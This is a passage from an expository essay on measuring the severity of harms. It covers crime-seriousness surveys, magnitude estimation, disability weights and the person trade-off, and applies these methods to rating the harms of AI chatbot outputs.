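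When a description gave no outcome, raters evidently imagined one. They seem to have imagined something much worse than a single mild illness for the factory, so stating that illness cut the score almost in half. They seem to have imagined little worse than a trip to the doctor for the cooking oil. An evaluator who compared the two offences without outcomes would conclude that the pollution was 1.7 times as serious, but the ratio falls to 1.1 when both descriptions include a death. Much of the difference in the first comparison therefore reflects what people expect from factories and cooking oil.

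These comparisons are not exact, because each respondent rated only 25 of the 204 items. The Bureau of Justice Statistics report suggests this may explain why a bomb that slightly injures 20 people scored 30.5, while one that slightly injures a single person scored 33.0. A respondent who saw only one of these items could not compare the two. Still, the drop from 13.0 to 6.9 is much larger than this 2.5-point difference.

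More detail does not always improve a case description, and raters should respond to only some details. In the 2013 disability weights, adding ringing in the ears to complete hearing loss raises the weight from 0.215 to 0.316, which is reasonable because ringing is a further symptom. A scale becomes unreliable when one description lists the consequences and another leaves raters to imagine them. Writers can guard against this by filling in the same fields for every case, such as who is affected, what happens to them and how long it lasts.

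Researchers can also test whether a case description needs a particular field. Salomon and colleagues randomly assigned respondents to compare conditions that would last either for the rest of a person's life or for one week. Across the 108 conditions that appeared in both versions, the results of the two versions had a correlation of 0.981. The relative severity of health states hardly depended on duration, as long as both people in a pair were ill for the same time. This supports leaving duration out of the severity weight and multiplying the weight by duration afterwards. Respondents were not asked to compare a week of blindness with a lifetime of it, so the result does not show that people consider the two equally bad.

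### Four ways to describe a model output

Most model outputs do harm only if somebody reads them and acts on them, so the case description can stop at several points along the way. Suppose a chatbot says that people can stop taking blood pressure tablets once their readings are normal. A rater could receive any of these descriptions:

| What the rater judges | Example of a description |
|---|---|
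| The text itself | A chatbot says that people can stop their tablets once their readings are normal. |
| The likely consequence | A person stops the tablets on a chatbot's advice. Their blood pressure rises and they have a mild stroke. |
| The difference the model makes | As above, but without the chatbot the person would have asked a pharmacist, who would have told them to continue. |
| The harm to a particular user | The person who reads the advice lives alone, had a stroke last year and cannot afford to see a doctor. |

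Judging the text alone takes little effort, and it works for outputs that cause harm as soon as someone reads them, such as insults. Advice and instructions pose the same problem as the polluting factory. Each rater has to imagine the consequences, and raters with medical knowledge will imagine different ones from the other raters. OpenAI's grader also has to infer the consequences.

Describing the consequence moves most of that guesswork from the rater to whoever writes the case, who must decide which outcomes are plausible. It also lets doctors or security specialists estimate how often the advice leads to a stroke or the code to a theft, while a broader group judges how bad a stroke or a theft is. If new evidence changes the probability, nobody has to repeat the severity survey.

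The difference that a model makes depends on what would have happened otherwise. Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *Quantifying Harm*, give a formal definition for actions that affect one person. If an action caused the outcome, its harm relative to an alternative action is:

- harm = the lower of (default wellbeing, wellbeing under the alternative) − actual wellbeing, or zero if this is negative

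The default is a level of wellbeing below which a person counts as harmed. The harm is the gap between how the person ended up and how they would have fared under an alternative, ignoring anything above the default. If there are several alternatives, the largest gap is used. For example, suppose the default is $10,000 and a user has $4,000 left after following a chatbot's advice. If the only alternative was advice that would have left the user with $7,000, the harm is $3,000. If that advice would have left $15,000, the harm is $6,000, because the $5,000 above the default does not count.

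The choice of comparison can change the result. Beckers and colleagues discuss a disease that kills half of untreated patients. One treatment cures 60 per cent of patients and has no effect on the rest, while a second cures 80 per cent and kills the other 20 per cent. With either treatment, 80 per cent survive. A rival definition compares each treatment only with doing nothing, which implies that the first harms nobody and the second harms 10 per cent of patients. Beckers and colleagues, who also compare the treatments with each other and use a different account of causation, put the figures at 16 and 20 per cent.

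A similar difficulty arises when a model gives an attacker instructions that a search engine would also have found. The reply did no harm by the simple test of what would have happened without the model, since the attack would have gone ahead anyway. Beckers and colleagues reject that test. Their account of causation allows an analyst to hold fixed what actually occurred, including that the attacker never used the search engine, so the reply counts as a cause. The simple test is still useful to a developer deciding whether the model should refuse such requests, who needs to know what refusal would prevent, while the causal account suits someone compiling a record of incidents the model contributed to.

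In either case, the help a model adds usually changes how likely an attack is to succeed without changing how much harm a successful attack does. It therefore belongs in the probability estimate, and including it in the severity score as well would count it twice.

Rose's objection applies again to the fourth description, this time for the person harmed. In *Safe for Whom?*, Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues (2025) measured how much the user's circumstances matter. They used advice-seeking posts on Reddit to derive 48 questions about health and money that anyone might ask, and put them to GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. People with professional experience in healthcare or financial advice wrote profiles of imaginary clients with low, medium or high vulnerability. A highly vulnerable client had several problems at once, such as debt, isolation and a chronic illness.

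A language model, o3, then rated every reply twice from 1 (highly dangerous) to 7 (exceptionally safe), once for a generic user and once using a client's profile. For highly vulnerable clients, including the profile lowered the rating from about 5 (safe) to about 3 (somewhat unsafe) across all three models and both subjects. For clients of medium vulnerability, the rating fell by about a point on health questions and hardly changed on financial ones. For clients of low vulnerability, it stayed the same or rose slightly.

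In a second experiment, the researchers tested whether users could close the gap by telling the chatbot about themselves. They added one, three or five facts from the profile to the question, choosing either the facts professionals considered most relevant to safety or those ordinary users said they would be most likely to disclose. The choice made no significant difference, partly because the two lists overlapped heavily. With more facts, the rating for highly vulnerable clients rose from 3 to almost 4, still about a point below the rating without a profile.

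The direction of the effect is more reliable than its size. Kempermann and colleagues did not check the model judge against human experts, and they warn that the exact numbers depend on the judge, its instructions and the scale. They also built the profiles to differ sharply in vulnerability, so a random sample of users would probably show a smaller average drop. The judge's single rating combined likelihood, severity and the adequacy of warnings, so the drop could mean that the harm would be more severe for these clients, more likely, or both. For example, losing $500 is more severe for someone with no savings, while a risky diet may be more likely to injure someone with diabetes.

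Raters and model judges need to be told what kind of user will read an output before they score its severity. Otherwise, each will assume an average user, and the score will be too mild for the people the output could hurt most. An evaluator can describe two or three kinds of user and have raters score the same consequence for each. It is best to publish the results separately for each group, because averaging them would require knowing each group's share of users.

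## Asking for ratios: magnitude estimation

In magnitude estimation, raters give each case a number in proportion to its severity, so a case they judge twice as bad gets twice the number. Sellin and Wolfgang built their crime index on this method.

### From free numbers to a score

The evaluator first picks a reference case, called the modulus, and assigns it a number. In the 1977 US crime survey, interviewers told people that stealing a bicycle parked on the street scored 10. A crime that seemed 20 times as serious should get about 200, and one that seemed half as serious about 5. There was no upper limit, and people could answer zero for anything they thought should not be a crime.

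Researchers then combine the answers to each case with a geometric mean, multiplying the n answers together and taking the nth root. If three raters give a mugging 20, 40 and 80, the product is 64,000 and its cube root is 40. The ordinary average would be 46.7.

Finally, the evaluator divides each case's geometric mean by that of the case used as the unit. If all three raters gave a petty theft 10, the mugging scores 40 / 10 = 4, so it is rated four times as serious as the theft.

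Because this ratio uses geometric means, it doesn't change when one rater uses proportionally larger numbers for every crime. If the third rater had multiplied every answer by ten, giving 800 for the mugging and 100 for the theft, that rater would still think the mugging eight times as bad. The two geometric means would rise to 86.2 and 21.5, but their ratio would still be 4. With ordinary averages, the ratio would rise from 4.7 to 7.2.

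A single zero makes the whole product zero, so the survey's staff changed every zero to 1, a tenth of the number for a bicycle theft. If four in ten people answered zero for a minor offence, changing those answers to 0.1 instead would have cut its score by 60 per cent. Magnitude estimation has a true zero in theory, but the scores of the most disputed offences depend partly on an arbitrary substitute for it.

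### From 141 cards to a national survey

According to the Bureau of Justice Statistics report on the 1977 survey, Sellin and Wolfgang turned the Philadelphia police crime code into 141 one-sentence descriptions and tested them on 17 people, who used a seven-point scale. Judges, police officers and students then rated the offences. For the final index, students at the University of Pennsylvania rated a refined set of 21 descriptions, some using an 11-point scale and others using any numbers they chose.

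Critics objected that such a sample could not represent the United States. Wolfgang accepted this and called the work exploratory. The 1977 survey was an attempt to do the work properly, and its designers spent more than a year on trials. They found that students gave nearly the same answers whether they read the crimes on paper or heard them read aloud, so Census Bureau interviewers could ask the questions in people's homes. They also found that long instructions confused people and that one person could rate only about 20 to 25 crimes well.

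The designers spread the 204 crimes over 12 versions of the questionnaire, and each person rated 25, including the practice items. The published summary gives the number of participants as 60,000, but the detailed account lists 59,431 people selected and 51,623 interviewed. About 80 per cent of the interviews were in person.

Interviewers questioned a separate sample in each of six months, and the average score for injuring someone fatally stayed between 33.0 and 40.0 times that for a one-dollar theft. This stability shows that a new sample would give similar averages, but not whether people were answering in proportion, since a habit shared by all six samples would produce the same wrong ratios every month.

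### The power law and the size of a theft

The argument that people can answer in proportion came from the psychologist S. S. Stevens, who had asked people to put numbers on sensations such as loudness. He concluded that judgments follow a power law:

- judged magnitude = k × (stimulus)^b

The constant k depends only on the units. The exponent b shows how fast judgments grow as the stimulus grows. If b is 0.5, for example, a stimulus has to be four times as strong to seem twice as strong. For any value of b, equal ratios between stimuli produce equal ratios between judgments.

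In the eighteenth century, Daniel Bernoulli proposed that the usefulness of money grows with its logarithm, so each tenfold increase in money adds the same amount of usefulness. Gabriel Cramer proposed a power function, in which each tenfold increase multiplies usefulness by the same factor.

Most crimes cannot help to decide between the two, because nobody can measure an assault in physical units and plot the judgments against it. Thefts can, because they come with a sum of money. The 1977 survey included simple thefts of several sizes:

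| Amount stolen | Score | Added since the row above | Multiplied since the row above |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 | 1.7 | | |
| $100 | 3.6 | 1.9 | 2.1 |
| $1,000 | 6.9 | 3.3 | 1.9 |
| $10,000 | 10.9 | 4.0 | 1.6 |

Taking logarithms of both sides turns the power law into a straight line with slope b. Between the smallest and largest thefts, the slope is:

- b = (log 10.9 − log 1.7) / (log 10,000 − log 10) = 0.81 / 3 = 0.27

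With this exponent, a thief has to take roughly 13 times as much money for the public to judge the crime twice as serious.

The amounts added more than double from the top of the table to the bottom, so a logarithm fits poorly. The multipliers fall from 2.1 to 1.6, so the power law is not exact either. But its predictions come within 10 per cent of the survey's averages, which is a good fit over a thousandfold range of money.

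The fitted line also set the unit for the whole survey. The researchers extended it down to a theft of one dollar, which nobody had rated, and divided every other average by the result. If the line bends below $10, all the published scores are too high or too low by the same factor, but the ratios between them are unaffected.

Lesieur and Lehman (1975), in *Remeasuring Delinquency*, repeated the original study with 563 students in New England, found several deficiencies in the scale and questioned whether seriousness can be measured at all. They also objected that plotting averages on logarithmic paper makes judgments look more orderly than they are. Wolfgang and his colleagues replied by refitting the line to individual answers. The exponent for simple theft rose only from 0.266 to 0.273, but the individual answers lay further from the line, so the law describes the public's average much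 better than any one person's judgments.

Applying the law to crimes other than theft also assumes that people judge a stabbing in the same way as a sum of money. *Moral severity is represented as a domain-general magnitude* offers some indirect support for this. Participants saw every possible pair of 20 moral violations and chose the more severe one. Their response times showed patterns also found when people compare physical sizes or numbers. One is the distance effect, in which people decide faster when two things are further apart. People do seem to have a sense of more and less severe, but that doesn't mean the numbers they give are proportional to it.

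### Matching crimes to lines

Researchers at the State University of New York at Stony Brook tried to test directly whether people give numbers in proportion to how serious they think a crime is. They used cross-modality matching, in which people express the same judgment in two ways, here by giving a number and by drawing a line. People judge the length of a line almost in proportion to its real length. If they also use numbers in proportion, a crime rated ten times as high as another should get a line ten times as long. The two sets of answers should then form a straight line with a slope of 1 when plotted on logarithmic scales.

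Forty undergraduates practised with lines and numbers, then used both to judge the seriousness of 30 crimes, ranging from noisy behaviour to a fatal rape. Plotting the numbers against the line lengths on logarithmic axes gave a slope of 1.6, so when one crime's line was ten times as long as another's, its number was about 40 times as large.

The researchers attributed this to regression bias, the tendency of raters to avoid extreme answers, which may be stronger for lines than for numbers. They corrected for it by raising each average line length to the power 1/0.56. According to a footnote, they had chosen this correction to bring the slope to 1.0. The corrected slope was 0.98, and they declared the scale valid, but a slope obtained this way is no evidence that the numbers were in proportion.

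Three smaller experiments followed:

| Students | Crimes judged | Slope before correction | Slope after correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 30, from trivial to fatal | 1.6 | 0.98 |
| 15 | 12 core crimes and the 3 gravest | No different from 1 | 1.03 |
| 15 | 15, evenly spaced in severity | 1.2 | 1.03 |
| 10 | 10, all very serious | Not given | 1.18 |

The second experiment is the best evidence for the method because it passed without help, while the first and third did not. The size of the paper may partly explain those failures. The students drew on sheets 14 inches long, which limited the lines but not the numbers, so the lines would be the faulty measure. But the students had also matched plain numbers to plain lines beforehand, with slopes of 0.87 and 0.90, so they could use both fairly well when no crimes were involved.

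In every experiment, number ratings and line lengths correlated at 0.98 on logarithmic scales. The two methods therefore agree closely on the order of crimes and on which gaps are wide or narrow, but their ratios can differ a good deal. In the national survey, a fatal stabbing scored 35.7 times as high as a one-dollar theft. If people had drawn lines instead, and the slope of 1.6 had held, the ratio would have been about 9.

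### Did the public answer in ratios?

Parton, Hansel and Stratton (1991), in *Measuring Crime Seriousness*, dismiss the laboratory work as irrelevant to the quality of the national survey. They have a point, since the students practised at length, whereas the people interviewed at home practised on three crimes. Parton and colleagues also argue that some of the survey's results can be read as showing that up to a quarter of respondents never made ratio judgments. Those respondents may have ranked the crimes or scored them out of 100 instead.

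The interviewers checked for misunderstanding by reading back the answers to the practice crimes, but only to confirm that the person thought each crime more or less serious than the bicycle theft, so someone who was only ranking the crimes would have passed. The survey left out 1,384 people who could not understand the task, about 2 per cent of those selected, and its staff discarded 49 questionnaires that gave every crime the same number. Neither step would have excluded someone who gave sensible numbers in the wrong proportions.

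If Parton and colleagues are right about a quarter of raters, the estimates are distorted mostly at the extremes. Suppose everyone thinks one crime is 100 times as bad as another, but a quarter of raters use a narrow range of numbers and rate it only 10 times as bad. The geometric mean of the ratios is 100^0.75 × 10^0.25, or about 56. The crimes are still in the right order, but the ratio between them is little more than half of what it should be.

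Their objection to the survey's comparisons between groups is harder to answer. Such comparisons are risky because groups may disagree about how serious the modulus is. Two groups might find a mugging equally bad, but one might think a bicycle theft half as serious as the mugging and the other a quarter as serious. With the bicycle theft fixed at 10, the first group would give the mugging 20 and the second would give it 40, although they disagree only about the bicycle theft. In the survey, black respondents generally gave lower numbers than white respondents. They may have taken crime less seriously or bicycle theft more seriously, and the numbers alone cannot show which. Dividing each group's answers by its own figure for theft removes the effect of the bicycle, but the groups may also differ in how seriously they take theft.

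A modulus can also widen or narrow the gaps between ratings, depending on how severe it is. The seven experiments in *Reluctance to Downplay*, with 6,075 American adults, found that people who start from a milder act readily condemn a worse one more strongly, but people who start from the worse act often condemn the milder one almost as much. A bicycle theft is a good modulus by this standard, since most of the other crimes on the list are worse, so raters mainly have to scale upwards. Fixing murder at 1,000 would probably have produced smaller gaps.

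Stevens suggested varying the modulus or doing without one. The survey's designers knew that laboratory researchers had dropped it and that it might worsen regression bias, but they kept it because most people in the trials felt more comfortable with something to compare against.

### When the worse crime scores lower

The modulus was also supposed to tie the 12 questionnaires together, since everyone compared their crimes with the same bicycle theft. It did so only roughly. The bomb that injured one person and outscored the bomb that injured 20 is the best-known anomaly, but the survey's published list contains others:

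| Less harm | Score | More harm | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bomb slightly injures 1 person | 33.0 | Bomb slightly injures 20 people | 30.5 |
| Arson causing $100,000 of damage | 24.9 | Arson causing $500,000 of damage | 22.3 |
| Beating, no medical treatment needed | 7.3 | Beating, victim sees a doctor | 6.2 |
| Robbery of $10 with a lead pipe, no injury | 7.5 | Same robbery, victim sees a doctor | 7.1 |

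About 4,300 people answered each questionnaire, so chance is unlikely to explain the larger of these gaps. The official explanation for all the gaps is that people saw different lists. Someone whose list contains many petty offences may give a bombing a higher number than someone whose list contains several killings.

Alternatively, people may really react less strongly when there are more victims. Cognition and Culture's *The scope-severity paradox* (2011) discusses work by the psychologist Loran Nordgren on this idea. It fits the two bombs but not the rest of the survey. In the survey's three other comparisons of one victim with 20, the crime with 20 victims scored much higher. In the arson and beating pairs, the scores are also in the wrong order even though the number of victims doesn't change, so differences between the lists are the simpler explanation.

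Such effects can reverse the ranking of two moral dilemmas. In *Moral preference reversals*, people who saw only one case rated killing someone directly to save many as worse than killing someone indirectly to save a few, but people who saw both cases ranked them the other way. An evaluator who cares about a particular comparison should therefore show both cases to the same raters. For cases on different lists, the table suggests treating gaps of up to about 15 per cent as ties.

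### Free numbers or a fixed scale

Magnitude estimation, which lets raters choose their own numbers, is harder to explain than a category scale such as 1 to 7 or 1 to 11, so using it needs a justification. Studies disagree about which method is more reliable, and the differences are small, so reliability doesn't justify the extra difficulty.

In *Measuring the Severity of Self-Reported Delinquency*, Kern and Bales (1980) had 172 criminology students rate 20 offences. Half of the students used free numbers and half used a category scale. Kern and Bales first removed ten students, including some who rated every offence below the modulus or rated a small theft above a large one. The two groups put the offences in almost the same order. Agreement among raters, where 1 means identical rankings, was 0.761 for free numbers and 0.727 for categories. *Social Psychophysical Measurement* (1986) reports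 the opposite. In its two experiments with 292 students, free numbers were slightly less reliable and slightly worse at telling cases apart.

The clearest difference appears at the top of the scale. In a trial with about 2,450 people in February 1977, the survey's designers compared free numbers with a scale that ran all the way to 1,000. Assigning the two versions at random, they obtained these scores, again as multiples of a one-dollar theft:

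| Offence | Free numbers | 1,000-point scale |
|---|---|---|
| Theft of $1,000 | 5.6 | 6.3 |
| Injury treated by a doctor | 6.9 | 6.9 |
| Injury needing a hospital stay | 9.8 | 9.9 |
| Fatal injury | 31.1 | 22.5 |

The two versions nearly agree for crimes the victim survives, but they diverge when the victim dies. Raters using the fixed scale had apparently used much of its range on lesser crimes and had little room left for deaths. Raters reach the top of a shorter scale sooner. In another study, prison inmates rated crimes out of 15, and incest, rape, homicide and arson all had median scores of about 14.

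The same trial weakens one argument for free numbers. Ratings of thefts on the 1,000-point scale also followed a power law, with an exponent of 0.26, compared with 0.24 for free numbers, and the fit was almost as good. A power law therefore doesn't prove that raters answered a ratio question, since people who answered a different question produced one too.

Wegener's *Category-rating and magnitude estimation scaling techniques* tested both kinds of scale on a range of sensory and social judgments. On average, category ratings behaved as interval scales, on which differences between scores are meaningful. Matching with several kinds of response, such as numbers and lines, gave a log-interval scale. Such a scale can show that the step from theft to mugging is the same multiple as the step from mugging to maiming, but not how large that multiple is, because raising all the scores to the same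 power would fit the judgments equally well. This agrees with the Stony Brook results, where lines and numbers differed mainly by an exponent. Wegener also found marked differences between individuals, so neither result holds for every rater.

Wegener's finding is more favorable to category scales than critics who doubt that the levels are equally spaced would expect. *Measuring the Unmeasurable?* (2025) points out that even if everyone uses a scale such as 0 to 10 in the same way, nobody knows how its numbers relate to the quantity they are meant to measure. The pretest is a reason to worry most about the top of a severity scale, where a short range forces raters to give very different harms similar scores.

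*How to show that a cruel prank is worse* (2026) reports experiments that found a more basic fault in category scales. Ratings on ordinary labelled scales made a humiliating prank look at least as immoral as a war crime involving murder, because people judge a prank against other pranks and a war crime against other war crimes, much as they would call a dog big compared with other pets. This result disappeared when the researchers used magnitude estimation with an explicit moral benchmark. The benchmark probably accounts for much of the improvement, because it gave everyone the same point of comparison. Adding a few fixed examples to a category scale might bring some of the same benefit.

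### Free numbers for model outputs

People who rate AI outputs are likely to make the prank mistake. A reviewer who spends the day on rude replies may give the worst insult the top mark, while a reviewer of biological risks gives the same mark to usable advice on spreading a disease. A shared modulus would help reviewers give these two cases different scores. It should have a score of 10 and be mild and easy to picture, such as a chatbot giving the wrong opening hours and sending someone on a wasted trip. Each reviewer should also rate both minor and severe cases from other areas.

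Letting raters choose any number would remove the scale's upper limit. On OpenAI's scale from 0 to 3, a reply that could lead to one death and a reply that could lead to thousands may both get a 3. If raters could choose any number, they could score the second a hundred times as high as the first. They may still keep their scores close together, though. In the crime survey, a bombing that killed 20 people scored only 72 times as high as stealing a dollar.

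Evaluators can easily apply two lessons from the crime surveys. They can include the same fraud with losses of $10, $100, $1,000 and $10,000, and exclude raters whose numbers fall as the loss grows. They can also first ask raters whether an output does any harm, and request a number only if they say yes. Most chatbot replies are harmless, so replacing zeros with an arbitrary small number would distort the results far more than it did for crimes.

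A model judge could produce magnitude estimates for thousands of outputs, but someone would first have to compare them with human estimates. *Measuring Scalar Constructs in Social Science with LLMs* (2025) uses a suitable design, in which language models score political texts directly or in pairs and the researchers check the results against three human-labelled datasets.

The main weakness of free numbers is that their ratios can't be trusted in decisions that multiply severity by probability. In the earlier discussion of refusal thresholds, two requests had severities of 5,000 and 20 and expected harms of 5 and 2, so the first deserved stricter treatment. If the same raters had drawn lines instead, and the slope of 1.6 from Stony Brook applied, the severities would be about 205 and 6.5. The expected harms would then be 0.2 and 0.65, and the second request would deserve stricter treatment.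 Evaluators can check any decision this way by raising all the severity scores to a power of about 0.6 and recalculating. If the decision changes, they need a question that ties severity to something outside the raters' own use of numbers.

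## Asking how many people: the person trade-off

In a person trade-off, a rater imagines having to choose between two programmes and decides how many people one of them would have to help for the two to be equally good. The answer is a count of people rather than a score for the harm, so it does not depend on how the rater uses a scale from 0 to 10 or what they mean by "twice as bad".

Suppose a health ministry can either save 10 people from dying or cure some other people of a chronic illness. If a rater thinks that curing 50 people would be as good as saving the 10, one cure is worth 10/50 of a life saved, and the illness gets a disability weight of 0.2. A rater who thinks 20 cures would be enough gives it a weight of 0.5.

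Patrick, Bush and Chen introduced the method in 1973 as the "equivalence of numbers technique". The Norwegian health economist Erik Nord gave it its present name in 1992, according to *An Empirical Assessment of the Person Trade-Off* (Wittrup-Jensen and Pedersen, 2008). The original version compared lives saved. *When are person tradeoffs valid?* (Doctor, Miyamoto and Bleichrodt, 2009) gives the example of a decision maker who thinks that saving 500 people who will be blind is as good as saving 100 who will be fully healthy. Life with blindness is then worth a fifth of life in full health, so its disability weight is 0.8.

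### One's own health and other people's

Health economists already had three ways of valuing an illness, all of which usually ask about the rater's own life. In a standard gamble, the rater considers an operation that would either restore full health or kill. jefftk explains that someone who would accept a 20 per cent risk of death thinks the illness is more than 20 per cent as bad as being dead. In a time trade-off, the rater gives up years of life. If 40 healthy years are as good as 50 years with paraplegia, the weight for paraplegia is 1 − 40/50 = 0.2. On a rating line, the rater marks a point between the worst and best imaginable health.

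*A Generalized Measurement Model to Quantify Health* notes that people find probabilities difficult and may dislike risk, which distorts the results of the standard gamble. The time trade-off works only if the value of a health state does not depend on how long it lasts.

Governments use the weights to decide which patients to treat. Nord's further objection was that what people would sacrifice for their own health may not reveal how they want to divide treatment among strangers. They may want to put the sickest patients first, or to save disabled and healthy people alike. Nord therefore argued that researchers should ask about such choices directly. But the answers may combine how bad a condition is with what the rater thinks is fair, which is a problem for anyone who wants only a severity score.

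### The Geneva panel

For the World Bank's 1993 burden estimates, public health practitioners voted on a number between 0 and 1 for each of six classes of disability. Christopher Murray replaced the vote with person trade-offs for the full Global Burden of Disease study of 1996. *Disability Adjusted Life Years (DALYs) for Decision-Making?* (Fox-Rushby, 2002) describes his protocol, which he designed for groups of 8 to 12 health professionals.

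The panel met at the World Health Organization in Geneva in August 1995. Its members came from every region of the world and knew the conditions professionally, but none had them personally. They valued 22 "indicator conditions", ranging from vitiligo (patches of pale skin) on the face to quadriplegia and active psychosis. Each condition had a short definition. Blindness, for instance, meant being unable to distinguish the fingers of a hand at three metres.

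Panellists imagined that they could afford only one of two programmes. The first always gave 1,000 healthy people, who would otherwise die that day, exactly one more year of life. Murray compared it with two alternatives:

- **Life extension:** N people with the condition, who would also die that day, live for one more year.
- **Cure:** M people with the condition, who will live for a year in any case, spend that year in perfect health.

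If d is the disability weight, a year with the condition is worth 1 − d healthy years, and curing someone for a year adds d. The programmes are therefore equally good when:

- 1,000 = N × (1 − d), so d = 1 − 1,000/N
- 1,000 = M × d, so d = 1,000/M

For a weight of 0.6, N must be 1,000/0.4 = 2,500 and M must be 1,000/0.6 = 1,667. As a condition gets worse, N rises, because each year of life with it is worth less, and M falls, because each cure is worth more. These are some of the pairs, rounded:

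| Disability weight | Life extension (N) | Cure (M) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.09 | 1,100 | 11,000 |
| 0.20 | 1,250 | 5,000 |
| 0.60 | 2,500 | 1,667 |
| 0.85 | 6,667 | 1,176 |

Panellists answered both questions on their own and ranked the conditions. If their two answers implied different weights, they had to settle on one, using a table of matching pairs that Murray supplied. The people with the highest and lowest values then explained their reasons to the group, and everyone could revise their answers in private. The median became the panel's weight.

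Several hundred other conditions still needed weights, but nobody answered trade-off questions about them. Murray divided the scale into seven classes, with midpoints of 0.01, 0.07, 0.18, 0.30, 0.43, 0.60 and 0.85. The panel then estimated what share of the people with each condition belonged in each class, using the indicator conditions as a guide. In an example that Fox-Rushby reproduces, the shares are 35, 15, 15, 15, 10, 5 and 5 per cent. Multiplying each share by its class's midpoint and adding the results gives a weight of 0.20. Most of the study's weights were therefore professional estimates on a scale derived from trade-offs.

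Nine other groups of experts repeated the exercise, and jefftk reports that their average weights correlated well with those from Geneva. Fox-Rushby cites correlations above 0.9 between groups. But forcing every panel to reconcile its answers could make the panels agree with one another. Murray also published nothing about how widely individual answers varied.

### When both answers are sincere

In *The value of DALY life* (1999), Trude Arnesen and Erik Nord argued that the reconciliation step forces people to violate their ethical beliefs and devalue disabled people's lives. Fox-Rushby describes their example.

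A panellist thinks that blind and sighted people have an equal claim to be saved, so N is 1,000 and the weight for blindness is 0. The panellist also thinks that curing 5,000 people of blindness is as good as extending the lives of 1,000 healthy people, so M is 5,000 and the weight is 0.2. Both answers are reasonable, because someone can want to cure blindness without thinking that a blind person has less right to live.

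The protocol treated this as a contradiction. A panellist under pressure to remove it might end up with N = 1,100 and M = 11,000, which both give a weight of 0.09. The panellist has then agreed that saving 1,000 sighted people is as good as saving 1,100 blind people, and that curing blindness is worth less than half as much as before. The panellist believes neither statement. Keeping N at 1,000 would not help either, because the weight would then have to be 0 and no number of cures could equal a year of life. Arnesen and Nord called the published weights artefacts and proposed dropping the life-extension question.

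They had seen the method at a training workshop for European researchers in Rotterdam in May 1998. By their account, the trainers expected participants to value saving healthy people more highly than saving disabled people, because equal values would imply that being disabled was as good as not being disabled. Nygaard, another participant in a valuation exercise, wrote in 2000 that people in the group had resisted weighing some people's lives against other people's health. Nygaard also hinted that the answers might have formed two clusters, in which case an average would represent hardly anybody.

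The dispute is about whether the two answers have to match. The formulas imply that 1,000/N + 1,000/M = 1, which means that saving a person who remains blind, plus curing a blind person, is worth as much as saving a person who will be fully healthy. For the panellist above, the sum is 1 + 0.2 = 1.2. Mansley and Elbasha (2003), in *Preferences and person trade-offs*, proved that a rational, logically consistent person can give answers that don't satisfy this equation. It holds only for people whose views about social value have a particular form.

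Doctor and colleagues identify the assumptions behind the usual formula. One is that it makes no difference which individuals benefit, and another is that only each person's own chances matter, not how outcomes are spread across the group. The most contentious is additivity, the assumption that small improvements in health add up to a large one even when different people receive them. For example, if one patient is in fair health and another is in poor health, one policy might move each of them up one step, to good and fair health. A second policy might move only the sicker patient, by two steps, from poor to good health. Additivity makes these policies equally good, but a planner who wants everyone to benefit would prefer the first.

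Without additivity, a person trade-off still gives the ratio between the values of the two improvements in the question. But a researcher can no longer obtain other values by subtraction, such as inferring the value of curing blindness from answers about saving blind people. Doctor and colleagues tested the assumptions in an experiment and found only limited support for them.

### Do the weights devalue disabled people?

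Murray defended his approach by arguing that considered judgments favoured it. Arnesen and Nord quote him and his co-author Acharya, who wrote in 1997 that people in different groups consistently preferred to extend healthy lives "after appropriate deliberation". Deliberation can be useful, because first reactions to an unfamiliar question may be poor evidence of what someone values. But if deliberation includes a rule that excludes equal treatment unless the weight is zero, the rule is partly responsible for a consistent preference for healthy lives.

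Marie-Louise Essink-Bot and four colleagues, who had organised the Rotterdam workshop, offered a better argument in a published reply. Disability weights, they wrote, describe how severe health states are and do not assume that a disabled person's life is worth less. If a year with a disability counted the same as a year without one, they argued, preventing or curing disability would produce no measurable benefit, which would itself discriminate against disabled people. They also complained that Arnesen and Nord had surveyed only 11 other participants and left out the organisers. Arnesen and Nord answered that the organisers could hardly report what it was like to be a participant.

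Essink-Bot and colleagues nonetheless conceded that the two questions need not give the same value. Their argument justifies asking people what a cure is worth, but not asking them whom to save and then forcing the two answers to agree. Murray and colleagues proposed a new approach in 1999. The 2010 study used a related question, about the health benefits of two programmes, but only to anchor its scale.

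Disability advocates objected to more than the wording. Beise (2015) argues in *Disability Adjusted Life Years (DALYs)* that disability is often a social, economic and political problem, so there would be less reason to adjust the value of life years if disabled people had equal opportunities. Murray's panellists were told to consider the average person with the condition in an average social environment, so the weights include some of the harm done by badly designed buildings and unhelpful employers.

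Adaptation raises a similar problem. Some critics wanted lower weights to reflect how well people adjust to a disability. Murray and Acharya pointed out that this would make extending the lives of people with paraplegia look more cost-effective but make preventing paraplegia and providing rehabilitation look less cost-effective, so no single weight can favor all three.

Later work by Esposito and Hassoun separates two complaints about the DALY. The DALY gives less credit for saving a disabled person than for saving someone else, and it can rank an improvement in one person's health above saving a disabled person's life. If paraplegia has a weight of 0.57, saving a person with paraplegia for a year counts as 0.43 healthy years, while curing someone else of a condition with a weight of 0.5 for a year counts as 0.5.

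Two proposals in Fox-Rushby's review would reduce the damage. The economists Anand and Hanson suggested always publishing years lost to death separately from years lived with disability, so that readers who reject the exchange rate can still use the figures. The philosopher Norman Daniels suggested leading raters through arguments before they answer, because a good argument can show someone that their first belief was wrong. Murray's table of matching pairs only shows raters that their answers conflict, without giving them a moral reason to change either one.

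### What people say while they trade

Damschroder, Roberts and colleagues (2005), in *Trading people versus trading time*, listened to ordinary people as they worked through such questions. They recruited participants near a small Midwestern city in the United States, including at an airport and a laundromat, and analysed interviews with 64 of them. Everyone first answered a time trade-off about two imaginary friends with 50 years to live, then person trade-offs as a member of an expert panel. The researchers used each person's first answer to predict the later one. These are the medians for three groups of 20 to 22 people:

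| Programmes compared | Predicted from time trade-off | Actual answer |
|---|---|---|
| People with paraplegia saved, to equal 100 healthy people saved | 130 | 100 |
| People spared paraplegia, to equal 100 healthy people saved | 176 | 135 |
| People cured of moderate leg pain, to equal 100 cured of severe shortness of breath | 323 | 650 |

Only the difference in the first row was statistically significant. In that group, 91 per cent gave equal value to saving people with and without paraplegia, although only a quarter of their time trade-offs implied this. Considerations such as equality or avoiding prejudice were mentioned by 68 per cent during the person trade-off, compared with 5 per cent during the time trade-off. One woman explained that the time trade-off was about quality of life, while the person trade-off asked who was more worthy of saving, and "as people, I value them equally".

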